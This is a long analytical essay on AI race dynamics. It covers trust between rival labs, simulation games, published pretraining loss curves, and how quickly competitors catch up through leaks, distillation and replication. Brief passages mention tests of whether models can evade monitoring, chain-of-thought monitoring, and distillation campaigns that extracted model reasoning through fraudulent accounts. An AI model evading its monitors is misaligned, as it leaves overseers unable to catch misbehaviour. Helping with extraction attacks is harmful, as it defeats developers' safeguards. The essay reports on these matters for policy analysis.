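Take $a = 10$, $b = 0$, $c = 8$ and $d = 4$. Both companies do best when both are careful, but the inequality holds only if $p$ is above two thirds. A company that puts $p$ at 50% will cut corners, and so will a rival with the same doubts. If each can show the other evidence that raises $p$ to 80%, both will be careful, even though the technology and the market are unchanged. Secrecy prevents them from providing that evidence. Distrust can also reinforce itself, because a company that visibly loses trust in another gives the other a reason to trust it less.

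Trust isn't enough if a company would gain more by cutting corners alone than by joining its rival in being careful ($c > a$), and being the only careful one is the worst outcome. In that case, no value of $p$ makes care worthwhile in a single round. The companies would then need penalties for cheating, or repeated dealings in which each can punish the other later. Askell and colleagues also acknowledge that their simple model assumes companies can tell whether a rival is keeping an agreement, which real companies often can't.

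The evidence that builds trust is mostly about how companies behave. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies publish how they make decisions, explain why they release or withhold a system, invite visitors into their laboratories and let outsiders examine particular systems. They think some openness is necessary, though rarely full openness, and recommend increasing it gradually so that neither side risks much at any one step. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a newer analysis, *Racing to Ruin*, which likewise concludes that rivals need some transparency and trust to slow down together.

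Publishing methods could work against all this if it narrows the gap between rivals, since Askell and colleagues note that a close race makes cutting corners more tempting. In the inequality, disclosing conduct raises $p$, while disclosing methods may raise $c$.

### Simulated races

*Intelligence Rising* is a role-playing game about a race to build advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and drew lessons from them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Players formed four teams, representing two governments and two technology companies, such as the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent. In each turn, which represented about two years, a team chose up to two policy actions and divided its research effort among possible AI advances, without knowing the other teams' choices for that turn. It could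 keep its policy actions or its research secret afterwards. A facilitator then worked out the results. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to.

In most games, the companies advanced faster than the governments could plan for. Some government players were still dealing with misinformation and data governance while companies were pursuing mass automation of jobs or the most advanced AI in the game. Critics of secrecy predict this mistake. But the result partly reflects the rules, because the designers wrote the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments regulated early or invested in foresight.

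Secret actions also undermined agreements. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the most advanced AI jointly, some teams usually broke the agreement. A company might sign a treaty limiting its research and then continue it in private. Building up military force sometimes seemed less destabilising than building up cyber power. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest this may be because a military build-up is always public, while teams could often increase their cyber power in private. Espionage was also common, which fits Kokotajlo's belief that a state will obtain secrets a company keeps from the public.

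But when all research was public, the companies almost always raced. In quite a few games, the team in second place attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the most advanced AI, after learning of its project from published research or by spying. Public research revealed both a team's progress and methods that others could build on, so we can't tell from these games which of the two drove the race.

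The evidence is weak. It consists of the reflections of three facilitators who helped design the game, judged the players' moves and co-wrote the paper. They had written records for only 17 of the 43 games, and they did not compare groups that could keep secrets with otherwise similar groups that could not. The games do show how hidden information could mislead informed players and how revealing it could provoke them.

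### Hidden methods or hidden progress?

Most of the harms critics describe come from companies hiding their progress. If a company published the full architecture and training procedure of last year's model but concealed an AGI it was using internally, rivals would still have to guess how advanced it was, and legislators would still be regulating the wrong system. A company that hid its methods but reported the capabilities of its internal systems would avoid much of this harm, provided people believed its reports.

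| Who is misled | What would correct the mistake | Does it require published methods? |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals | Capabilities of internal models, and evidence of safety work | Rarely, and methods would help them catch up |
| Governments | Current capabilities and expected progress | Sometimes, as when a rule depends on training compute |
| Safety researchers | Access to current models | Often, for questions about why a model behaves as it does |
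| The public | Capabilities, risks and the company's plans | Rarely |

Safety researchers have the best claim to information about methods. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request in a well-known test. Its developers may have taught it to avoid harm in general, or they may have trained it on that test. Researchers with access to the model can try new requests, but knowing what the post-training rewarded would help them choose which ones to try. A company could show such details to auditors without publishing them, though most independent researchers still wouldn't see them.

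Outsiders can also use published methods to check a company's claims about its progress. For example, OpenAI published figures for GPT-3 that let them compare the model with others trained on similar amounts of compute. When a company withholds such figures, outsiders rely more on the company's own test results, which it may report selectively. How badly people have misjudged AI progress as a result is a historical question. The risk of being misled is greatest with internal models, because nobody outside the company can test them.

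## The case for publishing progress but not methods

Publishing progress but not methods could correct many of these mistakes and still protect a leader's head start. This compromise works only if a company can report its progress without revealing its methods and if outsiders can rely on what it publishes.

OpenAI published its progress but not its methods on 22 November 2026, when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the log-perplexity of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The Hindustan Times noted that AI developers usually guard such figures as trade secrets. Pachocki wrote that the decision "took some consideration" because of what competitors would learn.

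### Pachocki's argument

Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a program can use short codes for tokens the model rates as likely and long codes for unlikely ones. He thinks pretraining creates most of a model's abilities, and that prompting and reinforcement learning mainly draw them out. Nobody can easily predict which abilities will appear. GPT-3 turned out to be able to learn a task from a few examples in its prompt. GPT-4 could reason usefully in writing before it answered, which led OpenAI to train later models specifically to do so.

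Perplexity also stays useful for longer than ordinary benchmarks. Giving GPT-2 a modern benchmark would make little sense, and by the time of GPT-4, models had largely mastered the benchmarks from GPT-2's time. Pachocki expects progress in pretraining to remain informative even as the tasks people care about change.

Pachocki worries mainly that AI will speed up research on pretraining. For more than a year, OpenAI had been testing its models on open problems in mathematics. After it upgraded to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. He thinks deep-learning research could change just as suddenly, perhaps as soon as 2027, because researchers in that field have often missed simple ideas for years. He expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring too, but not fast enough to make it safe to speed up pretraining research as much as AI would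 allow.

He therefore wants developers to agree on how to evaluate the next generation of models, and how to attack the safety cases for them, before anyone uses those models. He also proposes common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second system checks the reasoning a model writes out for signs of misbehaviour. PYMNTS, a business news site, pointed out that he set no first limit and no date. Visible progress might make such an agreement easier to keep, but a company could publish its figures without accepting any limit.

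### What the numbers mean

To measure log-perplexity, researchers show a model a text it hasn't trained on and record the probability $p_i$ that it gave to each token that actually came next. For a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{log-perplexity}}.$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 to three successive tokens, its log-perplexity is about 1.03, and most of that comes from the last token. Its perplexity is about 2.8, which means it was as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens.

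The conversions below assume that OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual for cross-entropy loss. If it used base 2, GPT-4's perplexity would be 1.88 rather than 2.48, but the models would rank in the same order.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
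| Next range in which Pachocki expects new abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | 50–51% |

The gains look small because the scale averages over every token, including the many that are easy to guess. GPT-4 could encode 1,000 tokens of the test text in about 1,310 bits, and the model at 0.76 in about 1,100.

It's hard to say how much better a drop from 0.91 to 0.76 makes a model. No model can reach zero, because some of what programmers write is unpredictable, and Pachocki says nobody knows where the floor is. The drop would remove about half of the avoidable error if the floor is 0.6, but only about a quarter if it is 0.3. Pachocki expects the curve to flatten near the floor even as each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence, so a reader who saw it flatten might wrongly conclude that progress had stopped.

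### Three flat years and a steep fall

OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved for almost three years. thezvi saw little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 on the graph, and concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. During this period, in 2024, some observers thought AI had reached a plateau. Limited compute may partly explain why pretraining improved so little. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI didn't have enough chips for a much larger run, and researchers had found cheaper ways to improve performance.

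The curve then turned sharply downwards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data from the 13 published models. They left out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

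Pachocki attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and compute and less to automation, although AI had already made "meaningful design contributions" to the most recent models. An outsider gave a similar explanation using public information. In *gw's Shortform*, a short post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw thought OpenAI had fixed its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated ideas and then scaled up quickly with compute it already had. If so, the steep line may partly reflect a one-time gain from applying a backlog of research.

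OpenAI's internal model scored 0.732 in November. At the 2026 pace, the company would reach Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70 in roughly two and a half to four months. At the earlier pace, it would take about a year and a half just to reach 0.70. That difference matters to a government, but officials who had seen only the released models and their benchmark scores could not have made this estimate.

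### Why companies' scores don't compare directly

Companies use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. A tokenizer with longer tokens leaves the model fewer predictions to make, but each one is harder. Imagine that two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text (a byte is roughly one English letter):

| | Tokens | Log-perplexity | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
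| Model A | 250 | 0.91 | 0.328 |
| Model B | 220 | 1.00 | 0.317 |

Model B has a higher loss per token but predicts the text better overall. Bits per byte corrects for the tokenizer by spreading the total error over the length of the text:

$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{\text{tokens} \times \text{log-perplexity}}{\text{bytes} \times \ln 2}.$$

The same problem can arise within one company. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for GPT-4o's new tokenizer, which has a larger vocabulary than GPT-4's. If the new tokenizer needed 5% fewer tokens for the same code, GPT-4o's score of 0.904 would equal about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale, and part of the flat stretch would come from the tokenizer change. This wouldn't explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI had changed its tokenizer again.

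Companies also test on different texts, and bits per byte can't correct for that. Some text is easier to predict, and a model may do well on one kind and badly on another. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built *PALOMA*, a benchmark covering many kinds of text, because they didn't want to assume that perplexity on one kind would carry over to others.

### Microsoft, Anthropic and Google respond

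In response, Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, close to that of the pretrained model behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used the same tokenizer and, with permission, OpenAI's test set. Suleyman called this access "a special case" and suggested that other companies would need different test data and perhaps a different measure, bits per byte. Few rivals could do the same. Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and has a licence to its technology until 2032, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026).

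Anthropic at first published nothing. thezvi called on it to release its scores or explain why the measure was a poor one, but also suggested a legal reason for its silence. The company had just listed its shares and was in a "quiet period" until 14 December, during which securities law discourages new statements. Investors might also sue because such an important number had been missing from the prospectus. The AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin was less patient, arguing that OpenAI's decision to publish showed the figures couldn't be very sensitive commercially. But OpenAI had only judged that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks, and a company in a different position might lose more.

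Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December, ten days before the quiet period was due to end, so securities law evidently didn't prevent disclosure, though it may have delayed it. The most detailed account of the figures is in the Chinese AI outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, three successive Claude Sonnet models stayed at 0.279 from mid-2024 to early 2025, and Fable 5.2, the strongest released model, reached 0.237. An internal model from November had a loss of 0.225.

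*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan saying that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company uses its own data and units. The gap between these numbers and OpenAI's 0.732 therefore doesn't show that Anthropic is far ahead. Both curves are fairly flat for a time and then fall faster in 2026.

Anthropic's figures also show how far the public lags behind the company. An internal model reached a loss of 0.238 in August, almost the same as Fable 5.2, which Tech Trenches says came out on 9 November. That three-month gap is at the low end of Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months.

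Google's position is less clear. PYMNTS cites Google DeepMind researchers as saying that low perplexity doesn't prove a model is accurate. That is a fair point about the measure, but it doesn't show how well Google's own models perform. After Anthropic's release, some observers urged Google to publish its curve too.

### What perplexity misses

Post-training can make a model far more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Pachocki listed this among the weaknesses of his measure, and Kaplan made it his main objection to using loss as a limit. Anthropic compared OpenAI's published losses with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, or AECI, which combines results from many tests into one score. 机器之心 gives these figures:

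| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic found the same pattern in its own models, where the three Sonnet models with a loss of 0.279 scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Someone who followed only the loss curves would have missed most of the progress in those years.

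Even without post-training, loss is a poor guide to particular abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks to find out why scores are hard to predict. Researchers calculate a score from the model's probabilities in several steps, and each step weakens the score's link to those probabilities. For example, a model can become much better at predicting the right answer without scoring higher if it still ranks a wrong answer slightly above it. Pachocki himself says he doesn't know what abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70.

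Other published measures can suggest a different pace of progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. He found that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than prominent forecasts implied. OpenAI's pretraining was accelerating during the same period. A government that saw only the loss curve might overestimate how much useful work AI could already do, while the task data alone might lead it to miss how quickly the underlying models were improving.

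For this reason, Kaplan wants companies to keep tracking loss as an early warning and to add capability scores after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. A company can disclose its progress through all of these measures without explaining how it trained the model.

### Whether outsiders can trust the figures

OpenAI chose the test, ran it and reported the results. The test set is a fixed sample of the company's private code, so most outsiders can't repeat the measurement or check whether the sample is representative. Microsoft tested its own model rather than OpenAI's, and Cotra and colleagues worked from the numbers OpenAI had published.

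thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord was concerned that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubted this but thought it possible, partly because OpenAI had acknowledged that it used little test data. A small sample adds random error, though taking the same test reduces the effect on comparisons between models. A change in the training data could cause a more serious distortion. If OpenAI had trained its recent models on more code written in its own style, they would do better on this test without improving as much on other text. Pachocki concedes that the choice of data matters. GPT-2 and GPT-3 saw different kinds of text in training, so their ability to predict code is a poor guide to their general capabilities.

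OpenAI doesn't seem to have picked the test just to make its new models look good. Weights & Biases, which makes software for training AI, said OpenAI had used its internal code the same way for GPT-4.5, partly because models had often seen public test questions during training. The timing of the disclosure is more concerning, because OpenAI kept its curve private while it was nearly flat and published it after the steep fall. Pachocki's concern about what comes next may explain the timing, but a company that can choose when to report will find it easier to share good news.

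A company trying to impress investors wants a low pretraining loss, but a binding limit would tempt companies close to it to raise theirs. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, by three forecasters at the AI Futures Project (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), describes a hypothetical model that is very capable but never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing that letter a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text with a Z in it. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss subtler ones, such as an odd choice of training data. Kaplan adds that worsening the loss does a company almost no commercial harm, because customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss. To score worse on capability tests, a company would have to sell a weaker product or lie.

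Larsen and colleagues still supported the limits, provided that a reasonable third party judged compliance, and thought such a party could easily build a shared test set. The same arrangement would improve disclosure even if there were no limits. An auditor could keep the test text secret, run each company's models on it and publish the results in bits per byte. Companies would have to give the auditor access to their pretrained models, but would not have to show competitors how they made them.

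METR has already done something similar at Anthropic, with broader access. It investigated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR concluded capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This gives readers an outside judgement of Anthropic's progress, but they can't fully check it because Anthropic removed sensitive material before publication, including the analysis of what might slow future research.

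### What a rival learns from a loss curve

Like other announcements, a loss curve can encourage rivals to invest without showing them the methods. They can't even tell from the curve whether an improvement came from better ideas or more chips.

A rival with access to the same test also learns how far behind it is. Microsoft's model trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 0.058 on the test. That gap equals about four and a half months of progress at OpenAI's 2026 pace, but more than two and a half years at its earlier pace. Rivals without the test can estimate the gap only roughly, from capability scores and release dates.

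Comparing several points on the curve reveals a little about methods. GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, which suggests that OpenAI built both on the same or very similar pretrained models and that post-training accounts for most of the difference in ability. In 2024, when o1 was new, this information might have helped competitors decide where to invest. By late 2026, they were training their own reasoning models and already knew it.

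Loss figures are more useful alongside information about training compute. Exame, which calls Microsoft's model MAI-Base-2, reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, uses 80 billion of them at a time, and took 16,000 Nvidia chips 38 days to pretrain. OpenAI can combine these details with the score of 0.819 to judge how efficiently Microsoft trains its models, while Microsoft can't judge OpenAI's efficiency from the loss curve alone.

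Anthropic disclosed some information about its training compute on the day it published its curve. Its chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, each took fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and often far fewer, 机器之心 reports. He thought this mattered for regulation and pacing, since American laws use that number as a threshold for the strictest rules. But training compute is information about methods, and smaller competitors now know they may be able to reach the frontier without a larger training run.

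## Does withholding methods slow competitors?

A competitor that knows it could reach the frontier with modest compute still has to find out how. The case for secrecy depends on this taking much longer when the leader hides its methods. In the earlier inequality for Bostrom's reasoning, $d$ is the number of months of head start a leader loses by publishing, so the leader gains little from secrecy if $d$ is close to zero.

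Nobody can observe $d$ directly, because a company either publishes a method or doesn't, and we see only what follows from its choice. The available evidence is about how methods leak and how quickly rivals have caught up in particular cases.

### How methods spread without a paper

Employees take what they know to their next job. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions researchers who left OpenAI for the French company Mistral AI, and adds that researchers at different companies gossip. A contract can forbid a departing engineer to take code, but she will still remember which experiments failed. Staff move in both directions, though, and the richest companies hire heavily from universities and smaller rivals, so these moves don't clearly favour followers.

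Rivals also work methods out for themselves, especially once someone has shown that a goal is reachable. At first, outsiders knew only the outline of the architecture of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small team of academics nevertheless built a similar system, RoseTTAFold, within seven months, without knowing the detailed design, the training techniques or the exact measure of error that DeepMind had trained its model to reduce. DeepMind published its full paper on 15 July 2021, the same day the academics published theirs. On a standard measure of accuracy, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% and AlphaFold 2 about 90%, although Epoch AI estimates that the academics used only half as much compute. The outline was enough to achieve most of AlphaFold 2's accuracy, but the unpublished details may account for some of the remaining gap.

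Papers and hiring decisions can reveal a company's direction before it announces anything. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding individual reasoning steps and hired the researcher Noam Brown. Both pointed towards reasoning models well before the company released one.

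Theft is harder to assess, because victims may not notice it or may keep quiet. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. The New York Times reported the same year that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions, but had not reached the systems where the company builds its models. Neither case shows how much time a competitor saved.

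Distillation, the most extensively documented leak, lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities without learning how the other company produced them. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Epoch AI calculates that MiniMax alone may have obtained 100 billion tokens this way, assuming 10 million exchanges of about 10,000 tokens each. By comparison, DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil its own reasoning model, R1, into smaller ones.

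These accusations come from an interested party. Liu (2026), in *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?*, notes that Anthropic used them to argue for chip export restrictions, which it had long supported. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, have since made similar claims. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six Chinese developers and describes distillation as the core of the developers' strategy.

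Distillation works less well when the copy is small. R1 scored 71.5% on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. A rival also can't distil abilities that a product doesn't expose. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, a Moonshot model that had done well on general benchmarks. The model scored 32.2% on a test of developing software exploits, where the leading American models scored 76.2% with their outer safeguards switched off.

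A possible explanation is that Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would have taught Moonshot little about hacking. If so, restricting Claude's answers held Moonshot back in an area where ordinary access would have helped it. But Moonshot may have spent less effort on hacking. The explanation also holds only if Moonshot distilled Claude, as the American science adviser Michael Kratsios alleges.

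Computer security experts have long distrusted secrecy about how a system works. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace this view to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captured the system. They accept that hiding a design can make an attack harder, but consider it a mistake to rely on this as the main protection. An AI company's position is a little different, because its head start only has to last long enough for the safety work, whereas a cipher may have to hold for decades. But if the company can't tell whether its method has leaked, it doesn't know how long it can safely pause.

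### What GPT-3's paper left out

OpenAI published GPT-3's architecture and training settings in 2020 but withheld the training code, the dataset and the weights. In 2022, one researcher compared nine similar models to work out how much these decisions affected other developers. He recorded what each developer disclosed and when, then estimated how much time or money each piece of information saved, or would have saved. Two of his cases were direct attempts to match GPT-3. EleutherAI, a largely volunteer group, released GPT-NeoX-20B in February 2022, and Meta released OPT-175B that May.

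| Information about GPT-3 | Status | Estimated effect, with 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Training settings | Published | Saved EleutherAI 2 weeks (0 to 6) |
| Training code | Withheld | Cost EleutherAI 2 months (1 to 6) and Meta 2 weeks (1 to 6) |
| Large datasets and the code to prepare them | Withheld | Cost EleutherAI 4 weeks (1 to 10) |

He also estimated that knowing the settings saved 8% (range 1% to 20%) of the compute needed to replicate GPT-3, or about $440,000. EleutherAI had copied OpenAI's settings because it couldn't afford to search for good ones at that scale.

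The same omission delayed EleutherAI about four times as long as it delayed Meta, which had more experienced engineers. Publication would have helped the leading companies even less. The researcher was 90% confident that code published a year or more late would speed up their next models by no more than a month, because they already had equivalent private code. Publishing a model's code immediately could matter more if it contained a new idea.

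All these figures are one person's judgement, informed by interviews and project logs, so the ranges are wide. They also provide little evidence about the effect of hiding a method completely, because every developer in the comparison could read OpenAI's paper. Even with the paper, Meta took about two years to match GPT-3. It also needed chips, engineers and a reason to spend money on a copy.

The researcher predicted, with 70% confidence, that the three leading developers would publish less in every following year than they did in 2022. He also gave a 70% chance that, for five years, at least one developer would stay within a year of the frontier and deliberately spread its capabilities. Both predictions have held up so far. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's design in 2023 and DeepMind later introduced its embargo, while several developers have kept releasing strong open-weight models. He had suggested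 that Meta might be the one to spread capabilities, but Chinese companies have mostly done so.

### How long OpenAI's reasoning method stayed secret

The best natural experiment began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long chain of text before answering. OpenAI said it had trained the model with reinforcement learning and that accuracy improved with more training and more time to think. It did not explain the training procedure, and it hid the model's reasoning, partly for competitive reasons. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* explains that users saw only a brief and possibly unreliable summary of it.

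On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights, its full reasoning and a paper on how it had trained the model. Interconnects' *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* called it a true replication of OpenAI's o1. OpenAI never published its training procedure, so we can't be sure the two companies used the same one, but R1 did the same kind of thing as o1 at a similar level.

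DeepSeek started from V3, an ordinary language model whose architecture it had already published. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1?* confirms that R1 has the same architecture, with 671 billion parameters, of which the model uses 37 billion at a time. DeepSeek then gave the model problems with answers that a program could check. For each problem, the model wrote a group of $G$ attempts, and each attempt earned a reward $r_i$. The algorithm compared each reward with the group's average:

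$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

If one attempt out of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the correct attempt gets a score of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the text of the correct attempt more likely and that of the wrong ones less likely. Comparing attempts removes the need for a second network to estimate how well the model is doing. DeepSeek reported that an early version trained only this way improved from 15.6% to 71% on a difficult mathematics competition. It also described two other approaches that hadn't worked for it, which helps others decide where to use their compute.

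How long o1's secrecy lasted depends on what we count as catching up:

| Event | Time after o1-preview |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek shows a preview of a smaller reasoning model (November 2024) | 10 weeks |
| DeepSeek releases R1 and explains its method (January 2025) | 4 months |
| An updated R1 closes the remaining gap on a set of benchmarks (May 2025) | 8.5 months |

The last figure comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who ran many of the benchmarks themselves. They found R1 12 points behind o1 at first. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which uses a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, also found that R1 was the first really capable open reasoning model but didn't fully catch up. But Lockwood, in *DeepSeek R1*, points out that DeepSeek compared R1 with a version of o1 that was only about a month old. OpenAI had improved its model after September, so DeepSeek had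 to match a better model than the September one.

Closed competitors may have reproduced the basic method faster. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic did so within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, which seems plausible for a company with plenty of compute and experienced staff. A rival like that matters more to the lead-time argument than DeepSeek does, because the leader can pause only if its nearest competitor is far enough behind.

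OpenAI's secrecy probably delayed DeepSeek by less than the four months between the releases of o1 and R1. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it released only in late December. Even with OpenAI's full recipe in September, it would still have had to finish V3, adapt the recipe to its own chips and run the reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's November preview suggests that it had a working method within ten weeks, so withholding the explanation may have delayed it by several weeks to a couple of months. OpenAI also had the method for some time before September, and part of its lead came from not disclosing it during that period, when rivals lacked both the details and the knowledge that the approach worked so well.

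Allegations of distillation make R1 a less clear test of whether rivals can rediscover a hidden method. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that DeepSeek ran organised campaigns from at least 2024 to extract reasoning and other abilities from American models, and used the results to train V3 and R1. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter in which OpenAI told Congress that Chinese developers had "moved beyond chain-of-thought (CoT) extraction" to more elaborate techniques. If DeepSeek extracted o1's reasoning, hiding it from ordinary users wasn't enough to protect it. If it didn't, then DeepSeek worked out the method within months from public hints and its own research. OpenAI's advantage was short either way, but only the second case would show that secrecy about a method fails quickly.

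DeepSeek may also have been lucky in its timing. In *DeepSeek-r1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*, thezvi argues that developers had only just begun to scale up reinforcement learning, so a company could still afford to copy the leader. He adds that American companies were clearly ahead again within two weeks. A later improvement that takes thousands of expensive experiments to find might stay secret longer.

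DeepSeek made R1's paper and weights available to everyone, which allows a partial comparison with o1's secrecy. Willison (2025) quotes the researcher Nathan Lambert as saying that many Chinese companies needed only six months to get close to the best open models, and that some had started building foundation models after DeepSeek's success. These newcomers had much less experience than DeepSeek, but with its recipe and weights to study, they caught up in a similar time. Publishing may therefore have a larger effect on how many companies can compete than on how soon the nearest rival catches up, both of which worried Bostrom.

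Meta took about two years to match GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published its method, while DeepSeek took months to approach a later model whose method OpenAI had hidden. In 2020, few companies wanted to spend millions of dollars on a language model, but by late 2024 many were looking for the next breakthrough. Their money and motivation seem to have mattered more than whether OpenAI published its methods.

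### The gap between closed and open-weight models

Researchers now regularly measure how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a lag of three months for October 2025.

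In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the hacking ability of two open models with that of earlier closed ones. On 70 short tasks, the stronger open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched models released four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier.

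The American government's testing centre, CAISI, has found similar gaps in general ability. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that in April the centre had put DeepSeek's then-newest model about eight months behind.

| Measured by | What it compared | Lag in months |
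|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General benchmarks | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General benchmarks | 4 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek's newest model | about 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | about 6 |
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

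Cloutier and colleagues found that the time open models took to catch up with the first closed model of each new kind roughly halved with each generation. Open models took 8.5 months to catch up with the first closed reasoning model. An open model from Moonshot then took 4.8 months to overtake Claude Opus 4.5, which many experts regard as the first reliable AI agent.

These numbers don't show whether secrecy slows competitors. A four-month lag might have been one month if the leaders had published everything, and a longer lag could also arise because the followers have far fewer chips.

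Release dates can hide part of the leader's advantage. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before OpenAI released it. For Anthropic's Mythos, Cloutier and colleagues count 114 days between the end of training, which they assume was in mid-February, and the release of Fable. Let $G$ be the gap between two companies' releases, and let $h_L$ and $h_F$ be the months that the leader and the follower wait after training. The real gap is

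$$G + h_L - h_F.$$

An open model might match a closed one five months after the closed model's release. If the closed model's developer waited four months to release it after finishing it, and the open model's developer waited only one, the first developer was eight months ahead and had that time to study a model nobody else could match.

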